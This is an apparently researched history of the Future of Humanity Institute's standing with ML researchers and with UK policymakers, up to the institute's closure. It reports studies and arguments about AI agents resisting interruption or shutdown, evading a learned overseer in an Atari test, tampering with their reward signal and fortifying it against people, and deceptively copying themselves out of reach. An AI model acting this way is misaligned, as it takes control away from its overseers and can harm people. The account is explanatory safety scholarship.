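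Orseau and Armstrong cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, and reply with a counterexample. They describe an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but that can learn to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and prove that a version of it would not learn to resist interruption. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable, but Bostrom had called it only a tendency. The paper also assumes that the designers gave the agent the right rewards, while Bostrom was mostly worried about what would happen if they had not.

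The theorems did not cover policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, often without estimating the value of every action. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all of these methods could be made safe in the same way. Developers have since relied mainly on such methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the 2016 result does not apply to the systems that people now worry about most.

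Other researchers took up the problem quickly. They could find it interesting without believing in superintelligence. In 2017 a team at DeepMind included safe interruptibility in a set of small test environments for learning agents, and another group presented a paper at NeurIPS that extended the idea to several agents learning together.

### Human oversight in Atari games

Safe interruptibility is only useful if someone notices when to interrupt. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could watch for those moments for a few hours and then hand the job to a program. The team included FHI researcher Owain Evans and received funding from FHI and the Future of Life Institute.

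The researchers chose three Atari video games and defined one kind of event in each as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and it took over from the person for the next 12 to 24 hours.

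Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the researchers had wanted no deaths.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could benefit from dying. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data apparently had too few similar examples for it to detect this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the data and then retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of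 20.

An overseer with a good record failed once the agent found behaviour that the overseer did not recognise. This was not a treacherous turn, since the agent was not hiding anything and had found the trick by exploring at random. Bostrom had worried about a similar failure in the abstract, and Saunders and his colleagues could show researchers a video of this one.

They also tested an alternative, punishing agents heavily for catastrophes without blocking them. The agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Once an agent had learned to avoid a bad action, it rarely encountered the consequences, so it gradually forgot how bad they were. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

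Saunders and colleagues were frank that the method would not scale. They estimated the human time it needs as

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But the agent was a beginner and attempted catastrophes often. If an agent that already knew how to avoid most of them attempted one in every 100,000 observations, the same calculation would give about 110 days of continuous watching. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, they expected at least a year.

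Researchers who train robots have kept citing the paper. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes it as a way to train agents "without a single catastrophe", though that was true in only two of the three games. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) also cite it. Three citations are a small sample, but the latest came eight years after the experiment.

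### TruthfulQA

Evans later turned to language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions to measure how often such models repeat common falsehoods. Stephanie Lin and Evans were at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton was at OpenAI. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

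People often write that a broken mirror brings bad luck, so a model that imitates human writing better might repeat more mistakes of this kind. Arithmetic errors, by contrast, should become rarer as a model improves.

The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. The human figure was 94%, though it came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one model family, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth its size.

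There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, kept 437 that it did not, and used that experience to write another 380, so the test was bound to be hard for GPT-3. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by being vague. The smaller models did give less informative answers; the smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question by explaining what a mirror is. But larger models did worse in other families too, and on a multiple-choice version where vague answers were impossible, so the finding probably wasn't just an effect of the scoring.

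AI companies ran this test on their own models. Soon after its release, Lin and colleagues added results for models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI that had been evaluated outside their project. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on the test in March 2023. From 2023 until mid-2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, included it among the tests for its public ranking of open models.

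Machine learning researchers could not use FHI's philosophy as directly as TruthfulQA, which an engineer could run on a new model right away. They usually cited *Superintelligence* for a problem or a prediction, and a reader convinced by Bostrom still had to work out what to do next. Orseau and Armstrong, for example, had to supply their own definition and proof. This difference in use is a better comparison than raw citation counts, because philosophers, lawyers and economists also cite Bostrom.

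### The surveys of conference authors

FHI also reached ML researchers by surveying their views. Müller and Bostrom had drawn most of their respondents from conferences linked to FHI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used a much better sample. In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS (then NIPS) or ICML in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and Evans all listed FHI as an affiliation, and the team thanked Bostrom in the paper for inspiring the work.

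Grace later led a larger survey without FHI's name on it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses to an October 2023 survey of authors from six leading conferences and journals.

| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 2061 | 2047 |
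| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every job | 2138 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Call alignment one of the field's most important problems | 5% | 13% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |

The 2016 survey's question about alignment used an argument by Stuart Russell rather than Bostrom's version. The later survey summarized Russell's point as being that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Using Russell's argument was probably a good choice, because respondents' opinions of Bostrom were less likely to affect their answers than in Etzioni's poll.

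Many researchers seem to have taken the problem seriously without considering it urgent. In 2016, 70% of respondents thought that Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Officials who plan for unlikely disasters are used to preparing for events that may never happen, but a researcher choosing next year's project has more reason to pick something that will give results.

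By 2023 researchers were more concerned, though they still did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems. FHI cannot take much credit for the change. ChatGPT, which anyone could talk to, had come out in November 2022 and was probably more persuasive than any paper. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

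### Objections to the surveys

The low response rates are a weakness, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. To reduce this bias, both teams kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered payment. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get a response rate of about 10%. Their 15% was higher, but the sample could still be biased. They tested for this more directly by checking for differences linked to willingness to respond, and found nothing that would change the results much.

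The researchers who replied to the 2016 survey had fewer citations on average than a random sample of those who did not (about 2,740 against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues called these differences small, but they were large enough that the sample leaned towards less senior and less-cited researchers. Neither characteristic predicted when someone expected machines to surpass people, so this probably did not bias the dates much. It could still have biased the 5% figure, because that figure concerns researchers' fear of extinction, not the dates they expected.

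An independent survey by Toby Walsh produced dates similar to FHI's. In 2017 Walsh, whom the Lords AI committee later cited for the view that superintelligence was a distraction, asked AI and robotics experts an almost identical question. His AI experts gave a median of 2061 for a 50% chance and his roboticists gave 2065, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues report for the same comparison.

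The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet respondents in both surveys expected machines to do every job about 70 years later than every task. Their answers also implied later dates when they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when they were asked for the year it would reach a given probability. In 2023, the first method put one milestone 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away.

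The extinction questions have a similar fault. In 2023, one group of researchers gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI. The second event is only one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. The researchers may have found the outcome easier to imagine when the question described how it would happen.

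Grace and colleagues acknowledge these effects and cite an even more extreme case from a study by other researchers, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The graduates gave far lower numbers if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would change their minds so drastically, partly because those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. This reply is weak, since people who already fear a danger are likely to spend more time thinking about it.

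The surveys make it hard to argue that only philosophers took the possibility of extinction seriously, though they cannot settle whether the chance is 5%, 10% or much less. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment, depending on the question. Dietterich's objection that such questions plant the idea may explain some of the small answers, but it is less likely to explain why so many researchers answered 10% or more.

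### The report on malicious uses of AI

FHI reached both officials and researchers with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report whose warning about fraudulent emails had impressed the Lords committee. According to Sandberg, it grew out of a workshop that FHI organised in 2017. Its 26 authors included Shahar Avin from Cambridge, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei from OpenAI, Peter Eckersley from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights campaign group), and Miles Brundage, who had by then moved to FHI.

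This mix of contributors helped the report with both machine learning researchers and policymakers. Those from OpenAI knew what the systems could do, while others knew about security and government. The report, published in February 2018, covered attacks on computers, physical attacks such as those using drones, and political manipulation such as fake videos. Governments already had departments for all of these. The report also needed no assumptions about superintelligence, because the danger it described came from people with bad intentions and slightly better tools.

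The report was less comfortable for researchers, because it suggested that they think about misuse before publishing and sometimes share less. That went against the openness their field relied on.

The disagreement became public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Amodei had worked on both the model and the report. Many ML researchers objected that they could not check OpenAI's claims, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The critics were right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but the argument about when to withhold a model continued.

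Researchers did not entirely reject the idea that they should consider the consequences of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the possible social harms and benefits of their work, and the next year Dafoe and others at FHI helped write a paper on how to make such requirements effective. But FHI was one of many groups that wanted researchers to do this, and much of the pressure came from people concerned about bias and surveillance, so the NeurIPS requirement is not clear evidence of FHI's influence.

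### Who got the credit

Members of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could earn standing with researchers by writing technical papers, but most of that standing seems to have gone to them individually rather than to the institute. The clearest example is the interruptibility paper, which FHI announced as a partnership between Oxford academics and DeepMind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group in California, introduced Armstrong as its own research associate in its notice *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Both descriptions were accurate, because Armstrong was affiliated with both institutes. Newspapers called the work Google's "big red button", which left out both institutes and misdescribed the problem, since the hard part is stopping an agent from learning to avoid the button, not building it.

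Some of the warmest praise came from people who were already convinced. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking, but he had co-founded MIRI and had written with Armstrong on a closely related problem. The DeepMind test environments are better evidence of standing with researchers, though DeepMind also employed Orseau. The later robotics papers are stronger evidence still, because they came from researchers with no obvious reason to favour FHI.

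Working with DeepMind and OpenAI probably helped FHI's members more than publishing on their own would have. Their co-authors could help them turn a worry into a theorem or test that researchers recognised, and FHI gave them time to work on problems that few computer science departments would have funded. But an engineer could trust the result without trusting the institute or agreeing with Bostrom about anything. TruthfulQA gives Lin and Evans's affiliation only as "University of Oxford", and even Sandberg leaves the benchmark out of his list of the institute's technical safety work.

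## The 2023 turn in UK policy and how researchers reacted

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commons science committee began public hearings on how Britain should govern AI. The first witnesses were Michael Osborne (listed by Exeter College, Oxford, as Maike Osborne) and Michael Cohen, one of Osborne's doctoral students. Cohen told the MPs that a particular risk of superhuman AI was "that it could kill everyone". Bostrom had said nothing like this to the Lords in 2017.

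Sandberg counts both witnesses as FHI staff, but the chairman, Greg Clark, introduced them by their Oxford posts and did not mention the institute. FHI could not advertise the connection either because, by Sandberg's account, it had lost the ability to update its website in 2022. The MPs therefore heard an argument close to Bostrom's from two people who worked on machine learning.

### What the witnesses told MPs

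Cohen thought that developers trained AI in broadly the way people train animals with treats. A dog learns to do what its owner wants, unless it finds the treat cupboard and helps itself. A bear trained in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force. Cohen thought a system much cleverer than people would act like the bear. It would seize whatever delivered its reward, then use as much energy as it could to keep control, leaving people "without any energy for ourselves".

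Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, took this to mean that nobody could prevent it. Cohen disagreed. He wanted governments to stop trying to define AI, since nobody can agree on a definition, and instead restrict one class of algorithm, agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Systems that only predict things or imitate people could stay legal. This proposal was more specific than anything Bostrom had recommended to the Lords, but the two kinds of system have since become harder to separate because developers now take models that learned to predict text and use rewards to train them to carry out long tasks.

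Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired the all-party group on AI, asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen said that today they could, but that a much cleverer system would avoid raising any alarm until it had copied itself to a machine nobody knew about. Bostrom had called this kind of deception the treacherous turn. Like many engineers before him, Metcalfe was unconvinced. He called it "an unrealistic scenario" and asked about checking that a system gives repeatable results. Cohen replied that tests would not help much against a truly catastrophic failure.

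Another MP, Aaron Bell, compared the worry to the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at that fear and dismissed it, whereas the fear about AI had held up under scrutiny. But his FHI colleagues Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand had argued in 2010 that the accelerator's safety analyses were somewhat flawed, because when experts calculate a tiny chance of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger than the number they calculate. The same caution applies to Cohen's argument that catastrophe is likely, which also depends on several steps being right.

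Cohen saw a small chance of such a system within five years and some chance that it would take another 60. Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said, called the bleak scenario "realistic" and compared humanity's position to the dodo's. Seven years earlier, Osborne had told the Science and Technology Committee that general-purpose AI was "a very distant prospect". By 2023 he thought that machines might match people this century, though not immediately, and said that language models had massively exceeded expectations. Osborne, an ML professor, had become more worried after watching the technology improve, which is not how Bostrom came to his view.

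Most of the other questions were about bias, policing, jobs and medicine. Osborne was often sceptical about current systems, and said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using scissors and a sticking plaster. When the Science and Technology Committee resumed in February, it heard from Google, BT and Microsoft, and from the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt.

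### The paper behind the warning

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) had set out the argument in full five months before the hearing. Marcus Hutter is known for the mathematics of idealised learning agents and worked at DeepMind and the Australian National University. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed magazine of the AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni had polled about superintelligence.

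The paper's main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to a learning agent as its reward. From experience, the agent can form two theories. It may be rewarded for the number on the box, as its designers intended, or for the number the camera reads. Until something comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are always equal, so the agent cannot work out which theory is right from any amount of past data.

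The agent can test whether reward follows the camera or the box by holding a card in front of the camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the box usually shows 0.6, the card has a 1 on it, and the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead. If reward follows the camera, the agent gains 0.4 on every step, 400 in all. If reward follows the box, it wastes one step and loses at most 1. Even an agent that thinks the camera theory is only 1% likely would expect to gain about 4 and lose less than 1, so it runs the test. It then gets a reward of 1 while the box shows 0.6, so it drops the box theory and starts to care only about what the camera sees.

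A camera showing 1 is never perfectly safe. An asteroid might hit it, or a person might take the card away, and more energy can always make these slightly less likely. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe the agent building a fortress around its camera and competing with people for every joule on Earth. The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

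- The agent has no strong built-in conviction that the box is what matters.
- It is rational enough to see that a test is worth running.
- The test risks little reward.
- An agent in its position could, in principle, gain a great deal of power.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

The argument depends heavily on the first assumption. In the example above, an agent that gave the camera theory a probability of one in a thousand would expect to gain only 0.4, and might not run the test. If it planned a million steps ahead, the test would be worthwhile again. A very short-sighted agent would have little reason to run it. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness, or myopia, as one of several remedies, and they have doubts about each. Another is to train the agent to imitate people. A third, quantilization, has the agent choose at random from a set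 of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best.

A more basic objection, which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner had made in July 2022, is that a system trained with rewards may never come to want reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever habits happened to produce it, just as a child praised for sharing may come to like sharing without caring about praise. The 2022 paper is about agents that explicitly plan to maximise future reward, so Turner's objection does not refute it. But the systems that companies build may not be agents of that kind.

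The problem was familiar to ML researchers. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already analysed agents that interfere with their own reward in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which cited FHI's work on interruptible agents. It was Cohen who drew attention to the similarity with philosophy. In tweets quoted by Greek Reporter, he said that his paper reached the same conclusion as Bostrom and Russell, and that under its stated conditions catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely".

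The first public reaction came from Hutter's employer. The website Vice had reported in a headline that a DeepMind researcher had co-written a paper claiming AI would eliminate humanity. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the company then asked for its name to be removed. It said that Hutter had done the work in his university role and that the paper listed DeepMind in error. Cohen asked for a similar correction. DeepMind would not say whether it agreed with the paper, so its reaction is evidence of concern about publicity but not much evidence of what its researchers thought.

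### The hearing in the press

Most reports of the hearing included Cohen's line about killing everyone but left out much of the rest. The Independent reported that the researchers wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons, and Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* attributed this advice to Cohen. In the Science and Technology Committee's transcript, Osborne, not Cohen, brought up nuclear weapons, and he did so as a reason for hope. He said countries had controlled them fairly well for decades, so if everyone came to see advanced AI as equally dangerous, "perhaps" they could agree on something similar. Cohen's comparison was with a button on Mars that promises world dominance but kills everyone, so nobody who understood it would race to press it.

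At Futurism, Tangermann wrote that superhuman AI could kill everyone "in the wrong hands", which nearly reverses Cohen's argument that such an agent is dangerous whoever owns it. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* quoted a phrase that neither witness used in oral evidence, though it may have come from their written evidence. Osborne came closest, with a remark about technology that "perhaps eliminates all human life". The Week also repeated The Telegraph's report that AI could take control of its own programming, but Cohen had been talking about its reward.

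Other accounts were calmer. Despite its headline, TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) mentioned that the witnesses had also discussed benefits. Computer Weekly led with Osborne's warning that big companies were dropping safeguards to keep up with their rivals. *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI* (Mumby, 2023), published by Osborne's college, focused on bias and the arms race between companies and countries, and left out extinction. An ML researcher who saw only the headlines would have thought that two colleagues expected doom. The transcript included the assumptions, the proposed remedy and the possible 60-year wait, but few people would have opened it.

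### The Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The government's plans for AI regulation, published in March 2023, focused mainly on innovation and growth, but its tone changed quickly. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. Two years earlier, Ord had asked for an AI unit of three people costing £260,000 a year.

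Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned that spring about a race to build "God-like AI", became the taskforce's chairman. In September, he announced its first advisers and research leads in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023). The table lists them with their fields, using the names given in techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*.

| Person | Role | Background | ML researcher? |
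|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Head of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly at OpenAI | Yes |
| Matt Clifford | Advisory board, vice-chair | Technology entrepreneur | No |
| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy national security adviser | No |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No |
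| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief scientific adviser for national security | No |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | Doctor and medical leader | No |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford machine learning professor | Yes |
| David Krueger | Consultant on the research programme | Cambridge machine learning professor | Yes |

Four of the nine were ML researchers, including everyone chosen to lead or plan the research. None was a philosopher and none worked at FHI, although Krueger had co-written a 2016 paper with Evans and other FHI researchers. The closest to an FHI appointment was Jade Leung, who joined the taskforce from OpenAI that autumn. She had helped build FHI's governance programme but had since left the institute.

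The taskforce was keen to show that it had technical people. In its progress report, the UK government said it was "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". Computer Weekly quotes the taskforce's claim that its researchers had a combined total of over 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI, about ten times what the government had before. That implies the government started with roughly five years' experience, perhaps from a single person. The *First Progress Report* of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the taskforce, describes the board as "national security and ML leaders". Officials evidently thought ML credentials would make the project credible.

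The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". FHI was not on the published list of participating organisations. The list did include the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had left the institute in 2021; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had published *Future Proof* with Ord and his colleagues; and Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder.

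According to Mila, Britain then agreed to staff an international report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as chair. The UK government said the report set out areas of disagreement as well as consensus. Ministers had taken up the danger that FHI had described for years, but they asked an ML researcher to establish what was known about it.

The Commons committee moved in the same direction. According to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023), the committee thought the pace of development had made the debate over regulation less theoretical. The last of the twelve challenges it listed for governments was the possible threat to human life. By then, senior AI scientists and company heads had publicly warned of extinction, so the January hearing may not have made much difference.

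### Complaints from researchers and scientific bodies

Many researchers disliked this turn, but not all for the same reason. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and helped technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. The editorial did not show that the extinction argument was wrong. It was right that governments have limited attention, but a regulator could require tests for both bias and dangerous abilities.

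Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had made a similar complaint in March. Between them, they had studied the harms of language models for years. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development had cited their best-known paper in the same footnote as *Superintelligence* and the Cohen, Hutter and Osborne paper, and they objected to being grouped with those works. In their reply, they blamed the letter's approach on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and asked regulators to deal with exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power.

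BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, was more optimistic. In July 2023 it published a letter, signed by over 1,300 people, which described AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Many of the signatories work with computers but do not study machine learning, so the letter is a poor guide to opinion among ML researchers.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the most prominent people in machine learning, directed their complaint at companies. Just before the Bletchley summit, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would entrench their lead. Ng said that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. LeCun worked for Meta, which released such models and stood to lose from restrictions on them, so he was hardly a neutral judge of commercial motives. The suspicion was still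 reasonable, since Hogarth had himself invested in AI companies, including Anthropic.

Journalists concentrated on funders. In September 2023 Politico reported that people connected with the effective altruism movement were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. The following month it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding advisers in Washington. Critics could also point to the British taskforce, whose first four partner organisations included the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and ARC Evals, which was part of Christiano's research centre. But a shared funder does not prove that anyone gave bad advice. Few groups could test advanced models for dangerous abilities in 2023, and effective altruists had paid for several of them because governments and universities had not.

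The complaint about philosophers concerns FHI most directly. In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper arguing that the pursuit of general AI grew out of a set of beliefs with roots in eugenics, and they treated Bostrom as a central figure. They objected to his ideas and the history of those ideas, and would have done so even if he had never had any contact with policymakers.

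Only the reports about funders were mainly about access to government, and even in those, the people with access in 2023 mostly came from organisations other than FHI. In November 2022, before the taskforce existed, Gebru had also used an article in *Wired* to attack effective altruists' influence on AI research.

### Bostrom's email and the collapse of FTX

FHI's reputation had suffered for other reasons just before the hearing. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email to an internet mailing list. In the email he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He said he completely repudiated the email, but critics found the apology inadequate, partly because he did not plainly reject the idea of genetic differences in intelligence between racial groups and said the question was outside his expertise. Oxford condemned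 the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to Bostrom, the university told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

Bostrom apologised for the email 16 days before Osborne and Cohen gave evidence. A researcher who thought less of FHI at the end of January could easily have been reacting to the email rather than the evidence, especially if they worked on racial bias in AI. The email does not affect the argument about reward or Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence. But his standing depended on more than his arguments, and people had good reason to wonder about the judgement of someone who advised on the future of all humanity.

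FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had gone bankrupt two months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors and was later convicted of fraud. Nick Beckstead, who had written with Ord for the government's chief scientific adviser in 2014, ran FTX's charitable foundation and resigned with his team when the company collapsed. Any distrust of effective altruist money in 2023 may therefore have come from this scandal and had little to do with Whitehall.

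ChatGPT gave researchers and ministers the same reason, at the same time, to take advanced AI more seriously, so even if government access and scientific respect both rose, that would not show that one caused the other. FHI was also shrinking. The university faculty that housed it had frozen its hiring in 2020, and an institute that loses researchers will publish less and attract less notice, whatever it does in Parliament.

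### Did access change the institute's credibility?

FHI's access to policymakers could have lowered its credibility with researchers if they saw its work with government as lobbying, or thought that a small, well-funded circle had captured policy. Access could also have raised FHI's credibility, because a subject that ministers discuss at a summit no longer looks eccentric.

| Evidence | If access lowered credibility | If access raised credibility | What happened |
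|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | More researchers attack FHI for its role in government | Attacks on it fade | Many attacks on companies and funders, some from before 2023 |
| Joint work | Established researchers avoid people who advised MPs | More of them become co-authors | Cohen published with Bengio and Russell |
| Recruitment | ML researchers avoid government safety bodies | They join | Several joined in 2023 |
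| Surveys | Support for safety research falls | Support rises | 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023 |

Cohen's career is weak evidence that researchers were not penalised for speaking to Parliament. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* introduces him as a doctoral student about to join Russell's group at Berkeley. In March 2024, by then a Berkeley researcher, he returned to Oxford to give a talk on whether safety tests work if AI systems behave differently during them (Oxford Martin School, *'Regulating advanced AI systems' with Michael Cohen*, 2024). Metcalfe had dismissed much the same worry a year before. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) lists a paper by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, presented at the UAI conference in 2025. But these co-authors shared his concerns, and sceptics such as LeCun may have thought no better of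 him.

The taskforce's recruits fit the second hypothesis better than the first, though they also had other reasons to join, including access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy. Bengio lent credibility to the government, and he seems to have joined because he was already worried. UKTN (2023) quotes his complaint that far too little money had gone into protecting the public.

The surveys are the closest available measure of how researchers reacted. The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 69% by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, the hearing and the taskforce. It was 70% in October 2023, so nearly all the increase came before the UK's turn. The last survey closed before the Bletchley summit and therefore could not measure the summit's effect. None of the three included a question about FHI, and respondents could have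 wanted more safety research while still dismissing Bostrom.

By 2026 the public argument had moved further from Oxford. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone. Because he had worked at a leading AI company, nobody could dismiss him as a philosopher with no direct experience of the technology. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what people were supposed to do about the danger.

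No one appears to have measured FHI's standing with ML researchers both before and after the 2023 turn. Each hypothesis could be true of some researchers, since one who distrusted the institute's funders might have become more hostile while another who had never heard of it became curious. FHI closed in April 2024, and a survey now could only ask researchers to remember what they used to think.

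## Former institute members in government and AI laboratories

The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's recruitment and fundraising in 2020, so the institute was losing staff just as ministers were taking an interest in its work. Boris Johnson quoted Ord to the UN General Assembly in September 2021. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Several former members have since had more influence with officials or with machine learning researchers than the institute did.

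### How FHI closed

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg calls its last years a "gradual suffocation". He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In a statement to the Guardian, Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" and pointed out that most of his researchers by then were not philosophers.

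The university gave no public reason for closing FHI. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the team for an important contribution. The headline quotes Émile Torres, and the university's statement does not connect the closure with that accusation.

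Bostrom told Asterisk that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI, and that when he asked about his 1996 email, he was told it had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began about two years before the email became public. It may still have hurt FHI's chances of survival, because Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and, according to Asterisk, would not discuss the institute's future with his staff on the grounds that this was a matter for the director.

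Tom Ough's Asterisk article also reports plenty of criticism of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. The faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, so even this account relies mainly on people from FHI's side.

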